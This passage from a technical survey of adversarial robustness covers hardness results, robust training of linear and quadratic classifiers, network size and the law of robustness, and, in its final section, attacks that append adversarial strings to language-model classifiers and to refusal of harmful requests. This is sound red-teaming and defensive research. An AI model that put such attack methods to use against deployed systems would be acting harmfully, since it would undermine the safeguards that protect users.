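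In their task, the learner has to predict the bits of an error-correcting encoding of the first solution to a logical formula with k variables. Each useful example contains the formula and a position in the encoding, and its label is the bit at that position. The class has VC dimension one, and a learner with unlimited time can learn from a constant number of examples because it can read the formula and solve it.

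A learner with a number of examples proportional to k has seen most of the encoding and doesn't have to solve anything. If solving such formulas takes exponential time even for randomized algorithms, learning from a sufficiently small fraction of k examples also takes exponential time.

Adding a coordinate that reveals the label extends the result of Blanc and colleagues, who did not study robustness, to robust learning. Robust learning is then possible with few examples and a lot of computation, or with more examples and little computation. This tradeoff is compatible with the converse of Degwekar and colleagues, which assumes that learning stays hard for every polynomial number of examples.

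### Attackers and defenders with limited computation

The 2026 version of *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, by Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, compares attackers and defenders with different computing budgets. The attacker may submit any inputs, not just small perturbations, but the defender may flag suspicious ones.

They proved that, for a budget S, any classification task learnable with somewhat less than √S computation has an attack, a defence, or both, of the following kind. The attack has a budget of about S and fools every defender with a budget well below √S, using inputs that don't stand out. The defence has a budget of about S and holds against every attacker with a budget well below √S. If S is 10²⁰ operations, the opponents have far fewer than 10¹⁰.

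The proof treats the contest as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The winning side has a random mixture of strategies that works against every opponent. A mixture of relatively few strategies works nearly as well, which keeps the resources required near S.

The guarantees are modest. With one choice of constants, the attack causes errors on at least 10% of its inputs and changes the flag rate by at most one percentage point. The corresponding defence limits errors to 25%, except against attacks that change the flag rate by at least 0.005 percentage points.

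Public-key encryption gives an example in which the attacker wins. Each input consists of a public key, a visible bit and an encrypted bit, and the correct label is the bit that was encrypted. The two bits are equal in natural data, so the task is easy to learn. When the attacker chooses the visible bit at random, every efficient defender is wrong about half the time and can't tell the attacked inputs from natural ones. Earlier work needed fully homomorphic encryption, a more demanding tool that allows calculations on encrypted data.

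When the attacker and defender have closer budgets and a question has many acceptable answers, a task may have neither an attack that defeats every defender nor a model, fixed in advance, that resists every attack. Gluch and colleagues constructed such a task under several strong cryptographic assumptions. A correct answer must continue a long step-by-step calculation from the point where the question stops. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as new questions until the model can go no further, and uses encryption to hide how far the calculation has gone. A defender that does about √S more computation after seeing the question can continue from there, so it withstands attacks that would defeat any fixed model with the same training budget.

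## Linear and quadratic classifiers: where robust training is efficient and where it is not

Bubeck, Degwekar and their colleagues designed their cryptographic tasks to defeat every efficient learner, so we can learn little from them about the simple classes of classifiers that people train. Robust training can be as easy as ordinary training for halfspaces, but it is NP-hard for quadratic classifiers, even though ordinary training remains easy.

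### A robust halfspace from one linear program

A halfspace labels an input x by the sign of w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose the adversary can change each coordinate by up to ε. As in the Gaussian model, the worst attack on an example with label y lowers its score y(w·x + b) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The halfspace is therefore robust at this example exactly when

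y(w·x + b) > ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

This single inequality covers the whole perturbation set, a box with 2^d corners.

To run RERM on n examples, the learner needs weights that satisfy n such inequalities. Absolute values aren't linear, but an extra variable uⱼ can stand in for each |wⱼ|. Multiplying w and b by a positive number doesn't change the classifier, so the learner can also require the left side to exceed the right by at least 1. The result is a linear program:

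- minimize u₁ + … + u_d
- subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − ε(u₁ + … + u_d) ≥ 1 for every example i
- and −uⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every coordinate j.

This linear program has 2d + 1 variables and n + 2d constraints, and standard algorithms solve it in polynomial time. Any halfspace that meets the constraints is robust on the training set, and minimizing the sum selects the one with the greatest ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training example. Because halfspaces have VC dimension d + 1 for robust learning too, the solution has low robust error on new data if n is large enough. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019) proved in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* that halfspaces are efficiently learnable in this sense, with no loss of radius.

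An example in two dimensions can be solved by hand. Let ε = 2 and b = 0, with one positive example at (1, 4) and one negative example at (−4, 1). The two conditions are

w₁ + 4w₂ > 2(|w₁| + |w₂|) and 4w₁ − w₂ > 2(|w₁| + |w₂|).

Trying the possible signs shows that both weights must be positive, which simplifies the conditions to 2w₂ > w₁ and 2w₁ > 3w₂. If w₁ = 1, then w₂ must lie between 1/2 and 2/3. Without an adversary, any w₂ between −1/4 and 4 would work.

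The linear program requires 2w₂ − w₁ ≥ 1 and 2w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are w = (5, 3). Each example then has a score of 17, and the attack removes 2 × 8 = 16. The simpler weights (1, 1) also label both examples correctly, but the adversary can move the negative example to (−2, 3), where w·x is +1. With weights (5, 3), w·x is −1 at that point, so the label is still correct.

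### When an attack is enough for training

For ℓ2 perturbations, the sum of absolute weights in the condition becomes the length of w. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020) showed in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* that the learner needs only an efficient attack, not a formula like this. The attack takes a halfspace and a training example, and either returns a perturbed version of the example that the halfspace mislabels or confirms that there is none.

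The reason is that the robust solutions form a convex set. If two weight vectors classify a point correctly, so does every weighted average of them. The ellipsoid method, an algorithm for finding a point in a convex set, keeps an ellipsoid that contains the solutions and tests its centre. If the attack finds a point z with label y that the centre mislabels, then the centre violates y(w·z) > 0, a constraint that every robust solution w must satisfy. The algorithm can therefore discard at least half of the ellipsoid and enclose the rest in a smaller one. The number of rounds is polynomial in d and in the number of bits needed to write down the data and the solution.

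In the example above, an attack on the weights (1, 1) returns the negative point (−2, 3), which implies 2w₁ − 3w₂ > 0. An attack on the weights (3, 1) returns the positive point (−1, 2), which implies 2w₂ − w₁ > 0. Together, the two attacks produce both conditions. Adversarial training of neural networks also alternates between attacking the classifier and correcting it, but it has no such guarantee because the problem is not convex.

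The perturbation set doesn't have to be convex, because a halfspace that correctly classifies several perturbations of an example also correctly classifies every weighted average of them. Montasser and colleagues suggest rotations and translations of images as possible applications. For a convex perturbation set, an efficient attack exists whenever there is a fast procedure that either confirms that a point belongs to the set or returns a hyperplane separating the point from it. Montasser and colleagues also proved a near converse, that a fast way to check whether a halfspace is robust at an example can be used to build an approximate version of that procedure.

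### Random label noise

A single wrong label can leave the linear program without a solution. Montasser and colleagues therefore studied random noise that flips each label with probability η < 1/2. They assumed that some halfspace has zero robust error at radius ε on the correct labels. Since no classifier can predict the flips, the lowest possible robust error on the noisy labels is η.

Their algorithm finds a halfspace with robust error at most η + α at radius ε/2, or at any other fixed fraction of ε below 1. It works for every ℓp norm and runs in time polynomial in d, 1/α, 1/ε and 1/(1 − 2η). The number of examples required is proportional to 1/(1 − 2η)², so 10% noise requires about 1.6 times as many examples as no noise, and 40% noise requires 25 times as many.

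The algorithm minimizes a convex loss, a modified version of the usual hinge loss. The hinge loss is zero for examples that are correct by a sufficient margin, and otherwise grows with the distance by which the example falls short. An example with a flipped label far from the hyperplane would therefore have a very large hinge loss and could pull the hyperplane out of place. The modified loss also gives correct examples a small reward for extra distance, in the form of a lower loss. With 10% noise, the penalty per unit of distance is about 0.9 and the reward about 0.1. For an input far on the correct side, the expected penalty per unit is 0.1 × 0.9 and the expected reward is 0.9 × 0.1, so they cancel and extra distance does not change the expected loss.

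### Quadratic classifiers: when the attack is hard

A quadratic classifier predicts the sign of a polynomial of degree two, such as x₁x₂ − x₃ + 1. Ordinary training is still a linear program if some quadratic classifier fits the data, because the polynomial is linear in its coefficients. The robust solutions still form a convex set, so an efficient attack would again be enough for robust training, but computing the attack is the difficult step.

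Attacking a halfspace is easy because the worst direction for each coordinate depends only on that coordinate's weight. In a quadratic classifier, it also depends on the other coordinates. Take the polynomial x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ + 1.2 at the input (0, 0, 0), with ε = 1. To make it negative, the adversary wants every pair of coordinates to have opposite signs, but at least two of the three signs must agree. The lowest value the adversary can reach is −1 + 1.2 = 0.2, so the classifier is robust at this input. With three coordinates, the adversary can check all eight sign patterns. With d coordinates there are 2^d patterns, and finding the best one is NP-hard in general.

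That doesn't yet make learning hard. If the training set had only one input, a classifier that always gives its label would be robust. Awasthi and colleagues therefore constructed training sets for which only one quadratic classifier can be robust:

1. Start with a quadratic polynomial p(x) and a number t for which it is hard to decide whether p exceeds t at some pattern of ±1 values.
2. Add a coordinate z and consider the classifier that answers +1 when z is above p(x). Its boundary is the surface z = p(x).
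3. Choose random points on this surface, and turn each into two examples by moving every coordinate by exactly ε, once to the positive side and once to the negative side. If p(x) = x₁x₂ and ε = 0.1, the point (3, 2, 6) gives a positive example at (2.9, 1.9, 6.1) and a negative one at (3.1, 2.1, 5.9). Their perturbation sets touch at (3, 2, 6), so the boundary of a robust classifier must pass through that point.
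4. Use on the order of d² such pairs. The only quadratic boundary through all of the original points is then z = p(x).
5. Add a positive example with x = 0 and z = ε²t + ε. The adversary can lower z to ε²t and raise p(x) to ε² times its largest value over all patterns. The classifier withstands this only if that largest value is no more than t.

An efficient algorithm that finds a robust quadratic classifier whenever one exists would therefore solve an NP-hard problem. Awasthi and colleagues showed that the problem remains hard even if the algorithm is allowed some errors. Unless randomized algorithms can solve NP-hard problems efficiently, no efficient algorithm can always find a quadratic classifier with robust error below 25%, even when one with zero robust error exists.

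### What an approximate attack can achieve

Efficient learning is possible if the learner accepts a smaller radius. Awasthi and colleagues replaced each coordinate of the perturbation with a vector of length at most ε, and each product of two coordinates with the inner product of their vectors. This relaxed problem is a semidefinite program, which standard algorithms solve efficiently. Every real perturbation corresponds to a choice of vectors, so if the relaxed attack fails, the classifier is robust at that input.

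The relaxed attack can also succeed where no real attack does. In the example with three coordinates, three unit vectors at angles of 120° have inner products of −1/2, so the relaxed minimum is −1.5 + 1.2 = −0.3, although the true minimum is 0.2. At a radius of 1.1, a real attack also succeeds, because the true minimum falls to −1.21 + 1.2 = −0.01.

The algorithm projects the vectors onto a random Gaussian direction to get a real perturbation. Each coordinate then has a standard deviation of at most ε, so the largest of the d coordinates is of order ε√(log d). With a few repetitions, the algorithm very likely finds a perturbation at least as damaging as any within radius ε. It therefore either produces an adversarial example within a radius of order ε√(log d) or certifies that there is none within ε.

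Running this attack inside the ellipsoid method gives an efficient learner. If some quadratic classifier has zero robust error at radius ε, the learner finds one with robust error at most α at a radius smaller than ε by a factor of order √(log d). For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, that factor is about 2.8, ignoring constants.

Awasthi and colleagues also argue that efficient learners must lose a factor that grows like some small power of log d. Their proof of this uses different training examples, which fix each coefficient of the polynomial only to within a constant factor. That isn't enough on its own, because positive and negative terms can nearly cancel, and halving only some of them can then change the polynomial's largest value by much more than a factor of two. Placing examples further from the origin would fix the coefficients more tightly and should repair the argument.

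They adapted the relaxed attack to two-layer neural networks and tested it on MNIST at ε = 0.3. They drew 800 images at random from those on which the usual gradient attack had failed to fool an adversarially trained network. The new attack fooled the network on 244 of them, so the gradient attack had overstated the network's robustness. Each attack took about 200 seconds on a desktop computer. However, a better attack doesn't give an efficient training algorithm for these networks, because their robust solutions don't form a convex set.

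### Halfspaces with adversarial label noise

In the agnostic setting, the wrong labels can follow any pattern, and even the best halfspace may have a robust error R above zero. Checking whether a given halfspace is robust at an example still takes one line of arithmetic, but choosing which examples the halfspace should fail on is hard. Even without an adversary at test time, no known efficient algorithm does even slightly better than guessing in general, and hardness results suggest that none exists.

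Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, therefore relaxed the goal in two ways. For example, the learner may have a robust error of up to 1.1R + α instead of R + α, and it only has to withstand perturbations of radius 0.9ε instead of ε. Inputs have norm at most 1, measured in the same norm as the perturbation, so ε is a fraction of the largest possible input norm. In the last column, d = 1,000, ε = 1/4 and all constants in the exponent are 1.

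| Perturbation norm | Examples, up to constants | Running time | Exponential factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, or any fixed ℓp with p above 2 | 1/(α²ε²) | 2^O(1/ε²), times a polynomial in d/α | 65,536 |
| ℓ∞ | log(d)/(α²ε²) | d^O(1/ε²), times a polynomial in 1/α | 10⁴⁸ |

The algorithm builds on an online learner, which processes examples one at a time and updates its halfspace after each mistake. If some halfspace is robust on all the examples, the learner makes at most M mistakes, where M is of order 1/ε² for ℓ2 and log(d)/ε² for ℓ∞.

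To cope with wrong labels, the algorithm repeatedly picks a random training example on which the current halfspace isn't robust and gives it to the online learner. As long as the current robust error exceeds 1.1R, the best halfspace gets at least one in eleven of these examples right. If it gets every picked example right, the online learner makes at most M mistakes, so the robust error falls to 1.1R or below within M rounds. That is very unlikely in any one run, so the algorithm makes a number of runs exponential in M and keeps the halfspace with the lowest robust error. The log(d) factor in the ℓ∞ mistake bound increases the number of runs from 2^O(1/ε²) to d^O(1/ε²).

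If colour values range from −1 to 1, the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 becomes 16/255, and 1/ε² is about 254. The ℓ∞ running time is then about 10⁸⁸⁶ steps, even with the constants set to 1.

Much faster proper learners probably don't exist. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that no proper learner for ℓ∞ can reduce the exponent of d below the order of 1/ε², even if it is allowed to exceed R by 50%. They assumed that it takes exponential time to distinguish satisfiable logical formulas from those where every assignment violates a fixed fraction of the clauses.

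Their proof encodes a puzzle with k variables in the weights of a halfspace. If k = 400, a solution might combine the weights into 100 groups weighing 1/100 each, while a bad assignment leaves 400 separate weights of 1/400. The training examples add these up with random signs, which typically gives a sum of 0.1 for the solution and 0.05 for the bad assignment, so the solution withstands perturbations twice as large. The radius ε is of order 1/√k, so k is of order 1/ε². The best algorithms for the puzzle take time exponential in k, with the size of the puzzle as the base.

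The proof applies when the learner may give up only a small fraction of the radius. It is an open question whether accepting a tenth of the radius would allow a much faster ℓ∞ learner. For ℓ2, *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019), by the same three researchers, had already given a nearly matching lower bound, but it did not settle how fast improper learners can be.

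### Which hardness is due to robustness

Robust training can be hard because finding the worst perturbation of one input is hard, because minimizing robust error over the training set is hard, or because ordinary learning is already hard. The table separates these causes for exact training under ℓ∞ perturbations.

| Classifier and labels | Worst perturbation of one input | Robust training | Ordinary training |
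|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspace, zero robust error possible | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Halfspace, random label noise | Easy | Easy at a slightly smaller radius | Easy |
| Halfspace, adversarial label noise | Easy | Intractable | Intractable |
| Quadratic classifier, zero robust error possible | NP-hard | NP-hard | Easy |

Robustness causes the hardness only in the last row. With adversarial label noise, aiming for robustness can even make learning easier, because the learner has to match only the best robust halfspace, which may have many more errors than the best ordinary one. For ℓ2 perturbations and a fixed ε, the relaxed version of this problem can be solved in polynomial time.

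Unlike the cryptographic results, the hardness result for quadratic classifiers applies only to learners that output a classifier from the class itself. Learners that call robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) as a subroutine, such as Montasser's majority votes, still face the same difficulty, because each call would have to solve the same hard task.

For neural networks, finding the worst perturbation and minimizing robust training error are both hard in the worst case. But minimizing robust training error probably wasn't the main obstacle on CIFAR-10, since Schmidt and colleagues' wide network fitted the training set even under attack.

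## Network size: when a robust classifier must be much larger than an accurate one

A network can fit its training images even under attack and still be too small to be robust on new ones. The theorems of Hanneke and Shaeiri compare the learner with the most robust classifier in a given class, so they guarantee little if every network of a given size is vulnerable. A larger network has a higher VC dimension, which increases the number of examples in the sample bounds. It also takes more computation per example, roughly in proportion to the number of weights. If the number of examples grows in the same proportion, a network ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much computation to train.

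### Accurate linear classifiers that can't be robust

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, hypothesized that a robust classifier may have to be more complex than an accurate one, regardless of how hard it is to learn. In the first example, a version of the Bernoulli model, each feature matches the label with probability 51%. A linear classifier adds up some of the features and predicts the sign of the sum. An adversary can change each feature by up to 1/2.

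| Features in the sum | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 9 | 48% | 90% |
| 101 | 42% | nearly 100% |
| 10,001 | 2.3% | nearly 100% |
| 10,001, each rounded to ±1 first | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Random noise does little harm here. If every feature shifts by a random amount of up to 1/2, the error of a classifier that sums 10,001 features rises from 2.3% to 2.7%. But an adversary who shifts every feature by 1/2 against the label removes about 5,000 from a sum that averages 200.

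Nakkiran proved that, for classifiers of this kind, the robust error plus a fixed power of the standard error is at least 1, so the two errors can't both be small. This trade-off is a limitation of linear classifiers, because rounding the features removes it, whereas the similar trade-off in the data model of Tsipras and colleagues is a property of the distribution.

Rounding adds little complexity to a linear classifier, but in the second example the difference in complexity is exponential. The input has k random bits and, as in Prach and Lampert's construction, a faint extra coordinate that reveals the label. The label is a hard-to-compute function of the bits, and a robust classifier has to compute it.

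A random table of labels is hard enough, by a counting argument. There are 2^(2^k) possible tables, but S bits can encode at most 2^S different classifiers. Most tables for k = 40 therefore take about 2^40 bits to store, or 34 billion 32-bit weights, while the accurate classifier needs only one weight. Nakkiran considered such functions unlikely in nature and suggested a milder version, in which the function is hard only for networks of the size in use.

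A large classifier doesn't always require a lot of data. If the table is fixed and known in advance, the class can consist of a single large classifier, which takes no examples to learn. Learning needs more data when the class has to contain a robust classifier for each of many possible tables.

Some evidence suggests that trained networks lack the complexity that robustness requires. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that image classifiers that learn more complex functions tend to be more robust to gradient-based attacks, though this pattern didn't hold for one attack that uses only the network's scores. But a larger network may not help if it doesn't learn to use complex features. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this on artificial data with simple and complex features. When the perturbation was large enough that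 full robustness required both kinds, adversarial training produced networks that did no better than guessing, with or without an attack.

### Modest size for the training set, exponential size for new inputs

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) compares the size a ReLU network needs to be robust on its training examples with the size it needs to be robust on new ones. The units in a ReLU network output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

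Robustly fitting the training set is the easier part. If the set has n examples with d input dimensions, and the perturbation radius is less than a quarter of the distance between the classes, a network with on the order of nd weights, up to logarithmic factors, can achieve zero robust training error. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. Li and colleagues also proved that robustly fitting some training sets requires at least on the order of √(nd) weights, whereas about √n are enough to fit well-separated examples without an adversary.

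Distance between the classes doesn't guarantee that a small network can classify new inputs robustly. Yang and colleagues had shown that it guarantees a smooth robust classifier exists, but Li and colleagues proved that a network may need exponentially many weights to represent any accurate classifier for such data. This worst case is too pessimistic, since networks do classify photographs accurately. Li and colleagues therefore also required that a hyperplane separate the classes, so that a halfspace with d + 1 parameters has zero standard error and an efficient algorithm can learn an accurate classifier. Even under this condition, robust classification can require a network of exponential size.

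The proof hides a table in the data:

1. Divide the first d − 1 coordinates into a grid with K positions each, and set the last coordinate to 1/2. This gives K^(d−1) grid points.
2. Choose a label for every grid point. Move the point up slightly along the last coordinate if its label is +1, and down if it is −1. The hyperplane at height 1/2 now separates the classes, although any two data points are still at least 1/K apart in ℓ∞ distance.
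3. An adversary can undo the small shift and return every input to its grid point. A robust classifier must therefore give the chosen label at the grid point itself.
4. Suppose networks with M weights could do this for every choice of labels. A single larger network, with on the order of M³ weights, could imitate all of them. It would label the K^(d−1) grid points in every possible way, so its VC dimension would be at least K^(d−1).
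5. The VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most polynomial in its number of weights, so M must be exponential in d.

The argument also works if the classifier is allowed some errors. If networks of a given size can reach 90% robust accuracy for every choice of labels, the larger network's VC dimension must be at least 0.05·K^(d−1). The lower bound on M is then of order K^((d−1)/6). It holds for any perturbation radius below half the grid spacing, because the shift in the second step can be made smaller than the radius.

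The hard data resemble Prach and Lampert's construction, where robust learning takes exponentially many examples. A large network doesn't remove that requirement, because it would still have to learn the table.

With d = 3,072 and K = 15, which fits the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, the lower bound is about 10^602 weights. Photographs occupy only a small part of the 3,072-dimensional input space, so Li and colleagues also considered data on a smooth surface with k intrinsic dimensions. For suitable surfaces, the required size is at most exponential in k·log d and at least exponential in k.

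These bounds don't settle how large a robust classifier for photographs must be. Prach and Lampert estimate that k = 28 for CIFAR-10. With that value, the lower bound is about 360 weights if the classes are 16/255 apart and the constants are 1. The classes are actually farther apart, which makes the lower bound even weaker. The upper bound exceeds 10^600 weights even at the actual distance.

Li and colleagues conjectured that networks lose robust accuracy on new images because their expressive power is limited, not because of the training algorithms. The measurements on CIFAR-10 only partly support this. In the scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues, limited network size accounted for about 4 of the 26 points of robust error.

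### The law of robustness

Another argument for larger networks is based on noise in the training labels. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting n noisy labels smoothly in d dimensions takes on the order of nd parameters, while fitting them without requiring smoothness takes only about n.

They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in a function's output per unit of ℓ2 distance between inputs. If the output at some input is +1, no perturbation shorter than 1/L can make it negative. The theorem has three main assumptions:

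- **Isoperimetry.** The output of any smooth function is close to its average on nearly all inputs. A function with Lipschitz constant L deviates from its average by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere satisfy this, as do suitably scaled Gaussians. The data may also be a mixture of such distributions.
- **Noisy labels.** The labels lie between −1 and 1 and have an average variance of σ² > 0 given the input. Without noise, the correct rule could itself be smooth and simple, and no general lower bound on size would be possible.
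- **Bounded parameters.** The function has p parameters, whose size is at most polynomial in n and d, and small changes to them cause small changes in the output.

Suppose the function's mean squared error on the training set is g below the noise level σ². With high probability over the training data, its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order

(g/σ)·√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. With p = n and d = 10,000, this is of order 100 for constant g and σ. At some place, the output can then change from +1 to −1 within a distance of about 0.02, while a typical input has length 1. Keeping L constant requires p to be of order nd.

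The proof bounds the probability that any one fixed function fits the data. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, with L = c = 1 and n = d = 1,000. If the function's average output is at least 0, an output of −1 is at least 1 below that average, and the probability of an output that far below is at most 2e^(−500). About 500 examples have the label −1, so the probability that the function fits all of them is roughly e^(−250,000). If the average is below 0, the same argument applies to the label +1. A class must therefore contain about e^250,000 such functions before one of them is likely to fit the data. With 32 bits per parameter, p parameters can specify at most 2^(32p) functions, so p must be at least about 11,000.

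In general, the number of functions must be exponential in nd/L², and the logarithm of the number available is about p, up to logarithmic factors. Constants also matter in the example, since 11,000 is far more than n = 1,000 but far less than nd = 1,000,000.

For random points on a sphere, a simple construction matches the bound. It places a smooth bump at each training input, with a height equal to the label, and storing the positions and labels takes n(d+1) numbers. Projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions saves parameters but brings the bumps closer together and makes them steeper. Varying the number of dimensions covers nearly the whole trade-off between p and L.

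Training a large network and then compressing it doesn't avoid the law. If only s of the p parameters are non-zero, s replaces p in the bound, up to a factor of about log p. Bubeck and Sellke showed that the limit on parameter size is necessary for three-layer networks by giving a counterexample with unbounded weights.

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that the law holds for two-layer networks with arbitrary weights. Shmalo (2026) proves this in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* for ReLU and other piecewise-linear units, up to a logarithmic factor. Each unit makes the function bend along certain hyperplanes. Bends along different hyperplanes can't cancel everywhere, so a smooth function can't contain any sharp bends, even if the weights are huge. The paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026.

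### What the law implies for image datasets

Bubeck and Sellke compared nd with the sizes of real networks, a comparison they called "highly speculative". They replaced the number of pixels with a smaller effective dimension and treated the few per cent of images that good ordinary classifiers get wrong as the noise. The table gives their estimates and the same calculation for other dimensions and for CIFAR-10.

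| Dataset | Examples | Dimension | nd | Robustly trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 15 to 150 | 0.9 to 9 million | 0.2 to 3 million parameters |
| ImageNet | 14 million | about 2,000 | 28 billion | 0.1 to 1 billion in 2021 |
| ImageNet | 14 million | 40 | 560 million | 0.1 to 1 billion in 2021 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 28 | 1.4 million | 366 million in 2024 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 154 million | 366 million in 2024 |

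Earlier experiments on MNIST found that robust accuracy jumps from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reaches 95% at about 3 million. The law's estimate of the network size needed is roughly right, and closer than the classical rule of one parameter per example.

Bubeck and Sellke raised the "tantalizing possibility" that robust networks for ImageNet didn't exist yet because networks were about 100 times too small. That factor depends almost entirely on the assumed dimension of the data. They also cite an estimate that ImageNet's dimension is about 40, which would put nd within the range of networks that already existed. They caution that such estimates may not be the right measure of dimension for the law, since data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions.

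Bartoldson and colleagues' record network on CIFAR-10 had more than nd parameters, even counting every colour value as a dimension, but its robust error was still 26%. The law gives only a necessary size for smooth fitting, so having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness.

### Smooth fitting and robustness on new inputs

The law relates a function's training error to its Lipschitz constant, whereas robust error is measured on new inputs, so a function can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

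The function made of bumps is smooth and fits every training label, but in high dimensions a new random input is almost always far from all the training inputs, where the function outputs 0 and so predicts nothing. Conversely, suppose two Gaussian classes are far apart and 10% of all labels are flipped at random. A halfspace with d + 1 parameters can have a robust error close to 10%, the lowest possible, however many examples there are. The law doesn't apply to it because it doesn't fit the flipped training labels. Bubeck and Sellke noted that stopping training at the noise level would also avoid the law, and that the experiments on robust overfitting had already shown that early stopping helps.

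A large Lipschitz constant means only that the function is steep somewhere. Bubeck and Sellke pointed out that a function can fit the data even if its average squared slope is exponentially small. The law therefore doesn't by itself show that typical new inputs are vulnerable.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, addressed this by measuring a classifier's stability, the average distance from a new input to the nearest input with a different answer. Unlike the Lipschitz constant, this doesn't change when someone multiplies the network's scores by a constant. Their theorem covers finite classes of classifiers under isoperimetry and mild regularity conditions, with p the logarithm of the number of classifiers and at least n. If a classifier's training error is a fixed amount below the lowest standard error in the class, its stability is at most of order √(p/(nd))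 in high dimensions. With p = n and d = 10,000, that is a distance of order 0.01. High stability again requires p to be of order nd.

This average distance is closer to robust error because it describes typical inputs, but it can be large even when a minority of inputs are vulnerable. The theorem applies only to classifiers that overfit, and von Berg and colleagues bound the error on unaltered inputs, not the error under attack. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had both higher stability and higher test accuracy.

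Bubeck and Sellke called the relationship between training error, smoothness and robust error a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that Hanneke and Shaeiri cite for this connection, studies it for squared loss. If a function has training loss T and Lipschitz constant L, an adversary with radius ε can raise its training loss to at most (√T + Lε)². On new data, the loss of any function is at least the label noise variance σ², even without an adversary. A smooth function that fits noise therefore has a large robust generalization gap. For example, with coin-toss labels (σ² = 1), T = 0.25, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the robust loss is at most 0.36 on the training data and at least 1 on new data.

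More and colleagues then asked how smooth such a function can be. For arbitrary bounded data, they found that L must be at least of order n^(1/d), the same rate that *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) established without considering robust loss. This requirement is weak, since n^(1/d) is about 1.5 for n = 50,000 and d = 28.

They obtained a second bound by considering only functions whose squared robust loss on new data averages at most r. It depends on ε and on √(r/n). As n grows, it levels off at (σ − √(σ² − g))/ε, or 5 in the example above, while the first bound keeps growing, so the second is weaker when there is enough data. Neither bound contains the number of parameters. More and colleagues note that a statement about network size would need a further assumption such as isoperimetry, so the relationship between the law's size requirement and robust error remains open.

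Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that a majority vote over many classifiers could provide the capacity that the laws of robustness require, without enlarging any single classifier. They don't prove that voting and enlarging a network are equivalent, but earlier work established such an equivalence for ensembles of a simple type of network with random features.

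## Language models: what scale, adversarial training and longer reasoning do for robustness

On CIFAR-10, robustness has taken far more data and computation than accuracy, and it still lags behind. Researchers can also test this gap in language models because developers have released families of similar models in many sizes. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned two such families into classifiers so that they could tell unambiguously whether an attack had worked.

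The ten Pythia models have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters as classifiers, and the Qwen2.5 models have about 0.5 to 14 billion. All of them were first pretrained to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Howe and colleagues then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on 20,000 labelled examples per task.

| Task | Question | Accuracy, smallest Pythia model | Accuracy, largest Pythia model |
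|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Helpful | Which reply is more helpful? | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | Which reply is less harmful? | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| PasswordMatch | Are these two strings the same? | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Is the first word longer than the second? | 87.6% | 96.0% |

The attacks add a short string to the input. The weakest attack picks the string at random, and the stronger ones search for a string that misleads the model. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified examples that the model gets wrong after the attack. Unlike robust error, it excludes examples the model already got wrong without the attack.

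### Size without adversarial training

Larger models were often, but not always, more robust. On film reviews, a gradient-based attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and model size made no difference on the word-length task. The trend was even weaker for Qwen2.5.

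Howe and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5 models refuse harmful requests under attack, and found that robustness did increase steadily with model size. They attributed this to the models' safety training, since larger models learn more from each adversarial example.

Later studies also give mixed results. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested reward models, which score the quality of a text, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and attacks that insert sentences succeeded more often on larger models. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) found a clearer benefit from scale across 21 models that had to learn a task from examples in the prompt while an adversary flipped some of the examples' labels. But models with less than 70% accuracy on unaltered prompts had almost no robustness, so part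 of the trend reflects general ability.

### What adversarial training costs

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training examples, added the altered versions to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the unaltered data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. More rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on unaltered inputs usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training on full image datasets lowered accuracy. This robustness required no new labels because the attacked examples came from the existing training data.

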